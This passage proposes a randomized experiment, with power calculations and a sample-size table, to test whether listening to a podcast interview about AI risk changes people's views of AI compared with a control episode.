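Researchers could test whether the Yampolskiy episode changes people's views on AI by first surveying adults who have not heard it, including some regular listeners of the show. They would then offer a randomly chosen half money to listen to it, and offer the other half the same amount to listen to an episode of similar length that does not mention AI. Everyone would answer the same questions again a week later and six months later.

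To encourage participants to finish the interview, researchers could copy the quizzes used by Chmel and colleagues, but ask only about parts unrelated to AI, so that participants don't learn the argument from the quiz. Researchers could also let participants donate part of their payment to groups for or against AI regulation, which would measure behavior as well as opinion.

Some people will turn down the offer, and those who accept may be more curious about AI. Researchers should therefore first compare everyone *offered* the Yampolskiy episode with everyone offered the other one. This keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect. If the episode changes listeners' views by 0.1 standard deviations and half of the people listen, the average difference between the groups is only 0.05. The number needed in each group is roughly:

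participants per group = 15.7 / (c × d)²

Here c is the share of people who hear the episode because of the offer, and d is the episode's effect on them in standard deviations. The figure 15.7 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none.

| Share who listen because of the offer | Total participants if the effect is 0.2 | Total participants if the effect is 0.1 |
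| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | About 800 | About 3,100 |
| 50% | About 3,100 | About 12,600 |
| 25% | About 12,600 | About 50,200 |
| 10% | About 78,500 | About 314,000 |

Halving the share of participants who listen quadruples the sample the study needs, so a weak encouragement to listen could ruin it. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports that ads targeted at 28,582 X users who followed sources of health misinformation did not change whom they followed. An ad asking strangers to listen to a 134-minute interview would probably do little better, so the study would need to pay them.

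The first interview roughly halves the number of participants the study needs if people's earlier answers explain half of the variation in their later ones. If half also accept the offer, the effect is 0.1, and a fifth of participants drop out before the last interview, the study needs about 7,900 people in total, less than twice the number Chmel and colleagues recruited.

A third group could listen to Amjad Masad, the optimist from the episode before Yampolskiy's, which would require about 4,000 more participants. If Masad's listeners became less worried and Yampolskiy's became more worried, the guest's argument would matter more than Rogan's fear of AI, which came up in both interviews. If both groups became more worried, Rogan or the subject would be the more likely cause. The interviews six months later would show whether either change lasted.
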